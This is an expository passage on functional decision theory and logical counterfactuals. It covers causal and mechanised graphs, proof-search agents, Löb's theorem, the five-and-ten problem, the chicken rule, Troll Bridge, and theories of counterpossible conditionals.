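Two calculators are separate mechanisms, since an engineer can rewire one without touching the other. But it is unclear whether 6289 + 1047 would still be 7336 if 6288 + 1048 were 7000, because the same axioms determine both sums and the first has no equation of its own that one could delete. A decision function's outputs on similar inputs raise the same difficulty, as in the example of the two smokers.

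*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes two ways a deterministic model can accommodate an event that did not happen. An intervention keeps the background conditions and breaks a law, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and changes the background conditions. Either method works for a physical act. But a function's output on a fixed input has no background conditions to change, and only the laws of logic and mathematics determine it.

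The output also has only one possible value. Suppose an agent knows all the relevant mathematical facts and gives each of them probability 1. A constant is independent of everything, so every graph without cycles over those facts satisfies the product rule, and the test that eliminates bad causal graphs would eliminate none of them. If she has not worked the facts out, they can be correlated under her probabilities, but the sources of her uncertainty may not be independent. For example, someone who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will get both 70 × 8 and 7 × 80 wrong.

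Mathematical facts also entail one another in both directions. We can deduce either perfect twin's output from the other's. If we draw arrows both ways between the outputs, the graph has a cycle, and if we draw only one arrow, its direction is arbitrary. We could merge the two outputs into a single variable, but only if we already know that the twins compute the same function.

### The graphical proposal in "Two Attempts"

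In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein use a merged variable of this kind to try to formalise updateless decision theory, Dai's theory that FDT generalises. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A node for the algorithm A() has arrows to both players' acts. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives each player 2 and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so the algorithm should cooperate.

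They then consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they would want has an extra source of randomness, X, with an arrow to the opponent's act. The expected values are:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperation is better if the opponent matches her more than 75% of the time. A graph can therefore represent degrees of dependence, which a definition based only on a shared function could not.

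According to Soares and Fallenstein, nobody has explained how to get such a graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise her own algorithm in an opponent even if it were scrambled or written in another programming language. Finding perfect copies would not be enough, because the opponent who matches her 80% of the time may contain no parts labelled "copy" or "noise".

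It is also unclear how a change should spread from one logical variable to another. If the opponent's program calls A() and then sometimes reverses the answer, the effect of changing A() is clear. But another program may correlate with A() without referring to it, or may rely on a rough model of the agent's behavior. To draw the arrows for these programs, we must already know how one mathematical fact can "affect" another, which is what we wanted to learn from the graph.

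CDT already has some of this trouble. A causal graph represents an act by a single variable, although many transistors or neurons produce the act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the heat. Setting a function's output by hand seems to make this worse, because supposing that the function returned "left" does not specify how long the agent had to think before reaching that answer.

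*Two Attempts* remarks that if the agent knew how each output of A() would affect every other algorithm, she could treat the whole environment as one more algorithm and would not need a graph. This weakens the case for using graphs at all, since a graph records dependences but provides no way to find them. Soares and Fallenstein therefore looked for them in mathematical proofs instead.

### Two graphs for one set of beliefs

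The graphical account is incomplete as a definition of subjunctive dependence, because it implies that the prediction depends on the output if there is a suitable arrow, but we should draw that arrow if the prediction depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap.

An example shows how much the choice of graph matters. Suppose an agent is certain she will one-box and 99% sure the box is full. She knows the forecast is accurate if and only if it matches her output. She can write this relation as an equation in two ways.

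| | Accuracy as an independent variable | Prediction as an independent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 99% that the predictor is accurate | 99% that the prediction is one-boxing |
| Equation | Prediction := O if accurate, the other option if not | Accurate := yes if Prediction = O, no otherwise |
| Value of setting O to one-boxing | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of setting O to two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 |

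Both graphs are consistent with everything she believes about the actual world, and neither has a cycle or correlated noise. One-boxing is better by $979,000 under one graph, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under the other. Logic requires only that the three facts be consistent, so it doesn't determine which of the other two should change when she intervenes on one.

She can't settle the question from the predictor's past record alone. If the predictor was right about other people who two-boxed, then its forecasts have varied with choices, which the second graph does not explain. But a predictor who looks only at eye colour can also have an excellent record, and distinguishing the two would take an experiment like the one Casper's designer could run.

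Alternatively, she could be unsure which graph is right. Barbero and Yang allow for uncertainty about the equations by letting different possibilities obey different systems of equations. If our agent gives the first graph a weight of *w* and averages the two, two-boxing is worth $991,000 − *w* × $980,000, which falls below $990,000 once *w* exceeds about 0.00102. A very small suspicion that accuracy should be held fixed would therefore make her one-box. A causal theorist, however, is sure that the second graph is right about what the agent can change.

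### What Pearl's methods offer

Pearl's account does not define causation in non-causal terms either, because it also needs a graph to be supplied, and an intervention is itself a causal process. A circular definition of this kind can still be informative. The difference is that experiments can show that a causal graph is wrong. If a graph has an arrow from a drug to recovery, an experimenter can assign the drug at random and see whether more people recover with it than without it.

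MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare how one could gather the evidence each decision theory needs. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, did and got. For CDT, an experimenter must assign the agents' acts at random from outside the system, so that a predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignment. MacDermott et al. know of no procedure that would work for FDT, even in principle, and they call this FDT's epistemic problem.

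No experiment can make a function return something else on the same input. An experimenter could replace the agent's program wherever it runs and observe the effects, but that is an ordinary physical intervention carried out in many places at once. She would also have to know which systems run the program. If she left out a predictor's rough model of it, the result would wrongly suggest that the forecast is independent of the program.

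Yudkowsky and Soares find it somewhat reassuring that people often notice when others are predicting them and think about how their choices bear on those predictions. This is evidence that reasonable rules of thumb exist, but it helps less in Newcomb's problem, where thoughtful people who know all the physical facts still disagree about what to hold fixed.

### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make the required arrows easier to draw. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to her act, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism of the prediction. The rule takes over the work of the vague "disposition"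 in the usual causal graph. An FDT agent chooses the rule *r* with the highest value of

E(V | do(Rule = *r*)).

This arrangement also removes a cycle. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one if he expects one-boxing of any kind. What the agent sees then depends on the forecast, her act depends on what she sees, and the forecast is supposed to depend on her act. An agent who takes one box exactly when the million is missing would prove every forecast wrong, so no predictor could reliably predict her act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting accurate predictions depend on the rule and not on the act. Drescher's version of the problem already has this form, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

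Yudkowsky and Soares work out that version on a graph in which the forecast determines which output controls the act. Suppose that an agent who saw the second box empty would take both, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The expected values of her possible responses to two full boxes are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

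If she first conditioned on seeing the million, she would get $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 instead, and would take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates rules without conditioning on what the agent has seen. They classify FDT as updateless and also construct updateless versions of its rivals.

| Theory | What the agent does in the model | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
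|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | sets the act | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless CDT | sets the rule, with physical causes only | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT | sets the rule, with logical links as well | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The second row matters for subjunctive dependence because it lets an agent one-box in Newcomb's problem using a graph that contains only physical causes, if she sets her rule instead of her act. The predictor studied her, so her rule influenced the forecast in the ordinary way. In the termite letter, the physical graph likewise gives the same $990 in favour of refusing. An experimenter could find the arrows by assigning rules to agents at random. A causal theorist will reply that by the time the agent faces the boxes, her rule has already had its effect and she can only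 choose an act. But that dispute is about what to vary, not about whether some dependence is non-causal.

The twin dilemma is the case that needs a logical link. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each of its variables, and that "changing the agent's rule" could mean two things. If it means changing the physical result of compiling her source code on her own machine, the twin's rule does not change, and the shared code is a common cause of both rules. If it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, the twin's rule changes too, and an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the twin's.

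They draw this arrow from the agent's point of view, and on the twin's own graph it would run the other way. They mention mutual causation between the two rules as an alternative but don't adopt it. The arrow's direction depends on whose decision we are considering, whereas the shared node in *Two Attempts* has the same relation to both players.

Updateless EDT cooperates with the twin using only correlations between rules and results, so it needs no logical graph. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers regard as badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But the smoking lesion was supposed to separate dependence from correlation, so someone who accepts the substitute no longer has a definition of that difference.

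With an exact twin, the arrow is justified because the story specifies that both players have the same source code. Most partners only reason somewhat alike. We could draw an arrow between their rules in a mechanised graph and choose an equation that makes the link as weak as we like, but we would still have to decide whether one partner's rule would have been different if the other's had been.

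## Dependence as provable consequence

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt replaces the graph with a search for mathematical proofs. The agent is a program, and so is the world, which contains the agent's program as a part, perhaps several times over. Write A() for the act that the agent's program returns and W() for the outcome that the world's program returns. On this proposal, an act *a* leads to an outcome *u* if a formal theory proves

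A() = *a* → W() = *u*,

where the arrow means "if … then". The outcome depends on the act if the theory proves different outcomes for different acts. The theory is usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what a program returns, and even about what PA itself proves.

### Searching for proofs

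The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks, for each act in turn, whether PA proves that the act leads to that outcome. If no act passes, it moves on to the next outcome. It performs the first act that passes, or a default act if none does.

In their twin dilemma the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3, and there is none, since a cooperator gets at most 2. Nor is there a proof that defecting yields 3, because the twin would defect too and the payoff would be 1. The agent then looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2. The twin runs the same program, so PA proves this easily, and the agent cooperates. (The two failed searches assume that PA cannot prove which act the agent will perform.)

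The agent doesn't have to find its twin in the world's program first. Even if the twin's program is scrambled or written in another language, the agent will take it into account as long as PA can prove that the two programs return the same output. This removes one obstacle to drawing a logical graph. But the proposal assumes that somebody has already described the predictor or the twin as a program, so it does not settle what a physical system computes.

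No ordinary program can always tell when a proof doesn't exist, so the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define a good decision, not build a practical agent. A more serious limit is that the definition doesn't allow degrees of dependence, because a proof either exists or doesn't. When chance affects the outcome, PA may be unable to prove that any act leads to a particular outcome.

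### A false "if" part implies everything

In formal logic, "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, points out that once an agent in a deterministic world has chosen one act, the sentence "if the agent chose a different act, then Santa appeared" is therefore true. If PA can prove which act the agent performs, it can also prove this sentence. When the agent is an ordinary program that finishes, PA can always prove which act it performs by working through the program's steps.

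This definition fits subjunctive dependence badly, as the calculators show. PA proves that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so it also proves that if the sum were 7000, the calculator in Tokyo would be green. The definition would therefore make the calculator's colour depend on arithmetic.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example where their own algorithm fails. A program can return High, Med or Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, but it ignores the payoffs and always returns Low. Suppose somebody uses the algorithm to find out what this program should have done, and the algorithm considers Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3, and the algorithm recommends Med.

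An agent that evaluates its own acts has an advantage. Its action depends on the oracle's answers about PA, so a proof in PA cannot establish that action simply by running the agent. Whether the action is provable in PA in some other way depends on how the agent searches.

### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and nothing else is at stake. It looks for a proof of what each act yields, then takes the act with the higher proven payoff. It should take the $10, but it might not, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

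By Löb's theorem, PA proves a sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ. This may be surprising, since such sentences express only that PA's proofs are reliable. The proof of the theorem assumes that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" and uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ".

1. If PA proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
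2. Together, ψ and the fact that PA proves ψ imply φ. So if PA proves ψ, it proves φ.
3. PA can carry out the first two steps itself. With the assumption, it therefore proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", the sentence "if PA proves φ, then φ" is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

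Now let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. The agent finds this proof, and it also finds the easy proof that taking the $5 yields $5.
2. It prefers $5 to nothing, so it takes the $5.
3. It therefore doesn't take the $10. The "if" part of φ is false, so φ is true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, since it has the agent's program. It thus proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
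5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

φ is true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA has not proved anything false. But φ is useless as an account of what would happen if the agent did take it. Such sentences are called spurious counterfactuals.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the same result from the sentence "the agent takes the $5", and he identifies the step that can fail. The argument requires that a proof of φ exists and that PA can show the agent would find it before any proof that the $10 yields some other amount, such as the correct proof that it yields $10. Without the second condition, a similar argument would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself. The agent is harmed because it knows the order in which it searches.

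A badly designed search can produce the same failure. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from 2012, describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it and acts on it if it is valid. The program searches only for a proof that taking the $5 is the best choice. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the proof's conclusion true in the same empty way. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so checking that the proof is valid does not prevent the failure.

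Allowing only proofs that use the world's program and not the agent's would solve the five-and-ten problem, since the world's program shows directly what each act yields. But an agent that can't use its own program in proofs can't recognise a disguised copy of itself in the world, which was the advantage of looking for proofs. It needs proofs that use its program to find copies but not to predict its choice, and nobody knows how to separate these two uses in general.

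### Acting against any proof about oneself

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that prevents spurious counterfactuals. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not perform some act, and if so, it performs that act at once. This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe.

Slepnev shows how the rule works in Newcomb's problem. The world's program fills the opaque box if A() is one-boxing and then pays out according to A(). From the program's text alone, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42. The two results for one-boxing would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, there is no such $42 proof. The agent compares the two correct figures and one-boxes.

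The same idea gives a better definition of dependence. *Third-person counterfactuals* sets out two conditions for an act to lead to an outcome: PA proves that the act implies the outcome, and PA does not prove that the agent won't perform the act. For any act there are then three possibilities:

- PA proves exactly one outcome for the act, and the act leads to it.
- PA refutes the act, and the definition gives no answer.
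- PA neither refutes the act nor proves an outcome for it. The outcome is ambiguous, and again there is no answer.

This definition is better because it gives no verdict about the program that always returns Low, whereas the earlier one gave a wrong verdict. But it also gives no verdict about the calculators, the example Yudkowsky and Soares used to introduce subjunctive dependence. PA refutes "6288 + 1048 = 7000", so the definition does not imply that both displays would show 7000 if the sum were 7000. It covers only agents whose choices cannot be proved in PA.

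Benson-Tilsen lists further problems. The agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could immediately perform any act it gave probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

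A reader of Slepnev's post proposed a less drastic way to keep every act possible: give each copy of the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, then consider what usually happens when it performs a given act. Slepnev objected that different copies would need to make the same random choices. In the twin dilemma, if an agent that normally cooperates randomly defects on its own, its twin still cooperates, so defecting appears to yield 3. We could make the copies' random choices match only if we already knew which programs were copies.

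### Search orders and stronger theories

If the problem is that the agent knows the search order, a better order might fix it. Benson-Tilsen analyzes an agent that looks for each act's possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows. He assumes that the payoff depends only on the act and that PA can prove what each act yields. For each act, the agent then ends up with either the true payoff or the first one on its list.

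In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent's first guess for the $5 is correct. If its first guess for the $10 is $3, it takes the $5 by the Löbian argument. If that guess is $7, it takes the $10. A proof that it won't take the $10 would also prove that taking the $10 yields $7. The agent would then take the $10, so PA cannot prove that it won't. The guess of $7 is wrong, but it protects the agent because it is high enough to make the agent act against a spurious proof.

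An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance must start with the highest possible payoff to be sure that its guess is high enough. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that works for every set of payoffs, and it amounts to playing chicken. Soares and Fallenstein's agent follows such an order when it starts from the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent would not perform some act, PA would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, and the agent would perform either that act or another with the same proof. If PA proves only truths, the agent can't perform the act it provably avoids, and the other act really does give it the best outcome. A search order therefore doesn't let the agent avoid the chicken rule, and it requires an upper limit on payoffs.

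Other failures arise because PA proves too little. Suppose an agent gets a reward for the first of two acts if PA is consistent and for the second if it isn't. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it proves no outcome for either act. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, the new theory proves that the first act earns the reward. A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests trying PA first, then PA with this axiom, then still stronger theories, up to some limit. But none of these theories can prove its own consistency, so each fails in the same way when the reward depends on that. Soares and Fallenstein expect PA to be too weak in more ordinary cases too, when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

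Researchers have shown that if PA can prove that the payoff depends only on the act, an agent with a strong enough theory will choose optimally. But according to the post, this result compares the agent with other programs that might have been in its place. The comparison replaces the program, as Casper's designer does, so it does not show what would have happened if the same program had returned something else.

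### Preferring shorter proofs

A proof of a spurious counterfactual usually works by first proving that the supposition is false. For example, proving that the Tokyo calculator would be green if the sum were 7000 requires first proving that the sum isn't 7000, whereas proving that the display would read 7000 requires only knowing how the calculator works. Researchers at a decision theory workshop conjectured that a real consequence of a supposition has a much shorter proof than its opposite. Scott Garrabrant wrote up the conjecture but left it informal. If the conjecture were true, it would identify real consequences even for suppositions that PA refutes.

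A proof's length is an unreliable sign of whether it is spurious, as the 2012 post on self-fulfilling proofs had already pointed out. If the world's program performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the correct proof about the $10 must cover the whole calculation, while the spurious proof in favour of the $5 can omit it and stay short. An agent that looked first at the acts with the shortest proofs could then take the $5.

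*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with another pair of programs. The first act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second always yields 5. The agent performs the first act if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise performs the second. Intuitively the first act would yield 10, because PA is consistent. Yet PA proves that it yields 0:

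1. Suppose that the agent performs the first act and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent.
2. The agent performs the first act only if PA has proved that this yields 10.
3. PA can verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent performs the first act and gets 10.
4. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

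PA has no proof of the opposite, so judged by proof length, the conclusion is as secure as it could be. The post locates the error in step 2, which reasons backwards from the act to the search that produced it. This step is logically valid, but an intervention in a causal graph would cut the link between the search and the act. Limiting the length of the agent's proofs doesn't help, because the bad argument remains short, while any proof that the first act yields 10 must be longer than the limit. Otherwise the agent would find that proof and perform the first act.

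*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revises the approach, using a score between 0 and 1. A consequence scores close to 1 if it has a short proof from the supposition and its opposite has only a much longer one. The axioms now include the consistency of PA, even if that makes them contradict the supposition. The score then gives the intuitive answer, because "the first act yields 10" follows in a few lines from the world's program, while "it yields 0" requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. The score also stays away from 0 and 1 when a contradiction is easy to reach, so we could reason fairly confidently about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem was false, but hardly at all about one with a mistake in simple arithmetic. For a four-digit sum like the calculators', it would presumably give a weak answer. According to a later note on the post, this version has a counterexample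 too.

Despite these failures, *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length in its method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, but the method requires a more general notion of probability.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem came out of the search for counterexamples to proof length, and it also works against agents that play chicken. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a bridge guarded by a troll. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely, 0 if it wades through the stream instead, and -10 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means crossing while PA, the theory the agent reasons with, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the best outcome it can prove.

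Let φ be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The argument runs inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves φ and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different results for the same act, and the agent has performed it, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
5. So if PA proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

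The agent doesn't cross the bridge. That choice alone is excusable, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up is hard to accept. PA is consistent, so the agent would presumably have crossed safely, yet it reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent.

When the agent uses probabilities, the mistake also affects its decision. Suppose the agent maximises expected value but plays chicken, which means it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent finds a similar Löbian proof, becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and refuses to cross, even if the explosion would mean a loss of only 0.000001. A sensible agent would weigh a small risk of explosion against the gain of 10 from crossing.

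Learning from experience does not help if the agent also trusts proofs. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses at random to see what happens, and the troll counts random crossing as another bad reason. The agent may cross safely for good reasons many times, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. A stronger theory would not be a lasting solution either. An agent that assumed the consistency of PA could cross this bridge, but it would not cross one whose troll checked the stronger theory.

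One commenter thought the reasoning was sane when put in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, and only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that. The reply compared the agent to a chess player, who can't judge whether a move is insane until she has worked out its consequences. If she starts by assuming that only a madwoman would play it, she may reject a good move merely because she was going to reject it. Another commenter distinguished the agent from an observer. An observer who knows the program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the step is evidence that something has gone wrong, but the agent should not reason this way about itself while it is still deciding.

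That fairly describes the difference between evidence and dependence, and the post compares the problem to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency in PA takes the place of the lesion. It would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, but crossing doesn't produce it. Proof search doesn't account for this because it adds the act to what the agent knows and derives what follows, which is how EDT treats acts. Defining dependence as provable consequence therefore doesn't rule out the logical counterpart of the lesion.

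Some repairs make the trouble worse. The chicken rule gives the agent a way of crossing for a bad reason, which the troll can exploit, but without the rule the agent is open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" but argues that what an agent expects from an act should still equal its conditional expectation.

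### The axioms for causal counterfactuals

Another way to judge provable consequence is to compare its formal properties with those of causal counterfactuals. In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl gave three axioms for the effects of setting variables in a causal model. A participant at a 2015 workshop proposed testing whether provable consequence satisfies them. For this test, "if X were *x*, Y would be *y*" would be translated as "PA proves *x* → *y*", where *x* and *y* are now sentences.

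| Axiom | Setting variables by hand | Provable consequence | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Setting X to *x* makes X equal to *x*. | PA proves *x* → *x*. | Yes |
| Composition | If setting X to *x* already makes W equal to *w*, then also setting W to *w* doesn't change Y. | If PA proves *x* → *w*, it proves (*x* and *w*) → *y* exactly when it proves *x* → *y*. | Yes |
| Reversibility | If setting X and W gives Y = *y*, and setting X and Y gives W = *w*, then setting X alone gives Y = *y*. | If PA proves (*x* and *w*) → *y* and (*x* and *y*) → *w*, it proves *x* → *y*. | Not always |

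Reversibility fails, for example, when two bystanders who have nothing to do with the agent run the same program as each other, and PA can't settle whether that program returns "cooperate". Let *x* be "the agent one-boxes", *w* "the first bystander cooperates" and *y* "the second bystander cooperates". PA proves that *x* and *w* together imply *y*, and that *x* and *y* together imply *w*, but it doesn't prove that *x* implies *y*. When PA proves both premises of the axiom, it proves the conclusion only if it also proves that *x* implies at least one of *w* and *y*.

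In a causal graph without cycles, this cannot happen. At least one of the two variables is not downstream of the other, so setting the other leaves it unchanged, and the axiom follows. Logical implication has no such direction. Each bystander's choice implies the other's, as if each were upstream of the other. One commenter replied that even causal models can violate reversibility if they contain loops. If two variables sustain each other, both may be on or both may be off, and the rest of the model need not determine which. On that view, the failure might accurately describe how logical facts are related. The test's author agreed that losing reversibility was less serious than losing either of the other two axioms would have been.

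Satisfying the other two axioms shows little, though, because all three hold trivially if PA refutes *x* and therefore proves that *x* implies every sentence. So the axioms don't detect spurious counterfactuals. Pearl's framework also assumes that each variable has exactly one value after an intervention, and this condition, which the translation leaves out, does detect them. It fails in the five-and-ten problem, where PA proves both that taking the $10 yields $10 and that it yields nothing.

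### Editing the theory

Pearl avoids contradictions by deleting a variable's equation before setting the variable to a new value. The analogous step in logic would be to replace a fact in the theory with the supposed one and see what follows.

The simplest way to do this is to replace every mention of A() in the world's program with a chosen act. This gives the right result in Newcomb's problem, since both the prediction and the choice mention A(). But it misses a predictor who uses a slightly altered copy of the agent's program. To catch such copies, one would have to keep making the replacement for some number of steps while simplifying the world's program in PA. If this runs too long, PA proves from first principles what the agent really returns, and the contradiction comes back. A commenter on Slepnev's post notes that if we could find every instance of the agent in the world, and so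 knew where to make the replacement, we would already have solved the problem.

The same thing happens with arithmetic. Suppose we take the statements PA proves and replace "6288 + 1048 = 7336" with "6288 + 1048 = 7000". PA still proves that 6288 + 1049 = 7337, and subtracting 1 gives 7336 again. If we delete that sum too, we can still get 7336 from 6289 + 1047, or by adding the original numbers in the opposite order. A comment on *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* calls this the rederivation problem. A causal model does not have this problem, because once we delete a variable's equation, nothing else in the model gives the variable its old value.

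The post proposes a more thorough cut, which treats sentences as points in a network and connects two of them when a single step of inference leads from one to the other. In the logic it uses, every step has one premise and produces an equivalent sentence, so a proof is a path through the network. Removing one sentence doesn't block the proofs, because they can go through its double negation. The post therefore removes a set of sentences, chosen so that every path to the fact in question passes through at least one of them and none of them is unnecessary. We can then keep each sentence in the set or replace it with its negation, and look for what can be proved from the result without repeating the blocked inferences.

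For a given set, this yields definite answers in at least some cases. But an agent starts from a single supposition, such as "my function returns one-boxing", and the author could not find a rule for choosing the set that goes with it, even though the choice affects the answer. If we cut just before the two displays, we can suppose that both show 7000 and leave the rest of arithmetic unchanged, but we have to identify by hand that the displays depend on the sum. If we cut close to the axioms, we can't derive the old sum again, but we also lose most of what we need to work out the consequences. The post suggests that the context of a decision might determine where to cut, in which case the supposition alone would have no unique answer.

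## Conditionals with impossible antecedents

A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so it could not have been different. An FDT agent whose function returns "one-box" therefore supposes something impossible when she asks what would happen if it returned "two-box". Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. FDT requires some counterpossibles to be true and others false. With a perfect predictor, it should be true that the opaque box would be empty if her function returned "two-box", and false that it would be full.

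### The standard view

According to Lewis and Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. There is no possible world where 6288 + 1048 equals 7000, so on this account every counterfactual with that "if" part is true. Lewis said that if an impossible supposition were so, "anything you like would be true". *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek's survey of the debate, compares such counterfactuals to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing trousers, which is trivially true if the office has no zebras.

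Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, a different paper with the same title, reaches this conclusion without mentioning worlds:

1. Two counterfactuals are equivalent if their "if" parts are necessarily equivalent and so are their "then" parts.
2. If *A* and *B* were both true, *B* would be true.
3. If *A* is impossible, "*A* and *B*" is impossible too. The two are then necessarily equivalent, since neither could be true.
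4. By step 1, we can replace "*A* and *B*" with *A* in step 2. So if *A* were true, *B* would be true.

*B* can be any statement. If *A* is "the function returned 'two-box'", *B* can be "the box is full" or "the box is empty". On this view, every fact depends on the function's output, including facts about termites, lesions and the colour of a calculator in Tokyo.

Expected values are also wrong, because Stalnaker's formula weights each state by the probability of a conditional, and every conditional about the impossible output now has probability 1. Two-boxing is therefore worth 1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than anyone can win. The figure doubles if the agent also distinguishes rainy days from dry ones, because there are then four states instead of two.

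Williamson thinks that counterpossibles are all true, even those that seem false. Squaring the circle is impossible, yet it sounds false that if Hobbes had secretly squared it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Williamson suggests that we first accept that they would not have cared. We then follow a rule of thumb that once we accept one conditional, we reject any other with the same "if" part and an incompatible "then" part. The rule works when the "if" part is possible, but when it is impossible, both conditionals are true and we accept whichever occurs to us first. In Newcomb's problem, someone who thinks first of the predictor would accept that the box would be empty. Someone who thinks first of the sealed box would accept that it would still be full, and neither judgment would reveal a dependence.

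Kocurek objects that some philosophers who know that the "if" part is impossible, and who have no trouble with the zebras, still judge some counterpossibles false. Computability theory provides better evidence against the standard view. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and no algorithm can determine which formulas of first-order logic are valid. But if an algorithm could solve the first problem, an algorithm could solve the second. Matthias Jenny argues that theorists who study such relations are studying counterpossibles. If all counterpossibles were true, a solution to any unsolvable problem would solve every other, and there would be nothing to study. A defender of the standard view can reply that theorists could state the same results using an oracle that supplies the missing answers, but nobody has found an equally exact replacement for "the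 function returned something else".

### Schwarz's argument from reductio proofs

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published parts of his report. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues from the way mathematicians prove things by reductio ad absurdum:

1. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one. All the primes would then have a product *x*, and *x* + 1 would be prime. So there would be a prime greater than all primes.
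2. Mathematicians accept these conditionals because each "then" part follows from the supposition. They accept even the last one, which is a contradiction. They therefore seem to accept "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" whenever *B* follows mathematically from *A*.
3. If FDT in fact returns "one-box", it is mathematically false that it returns "two-box". Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.
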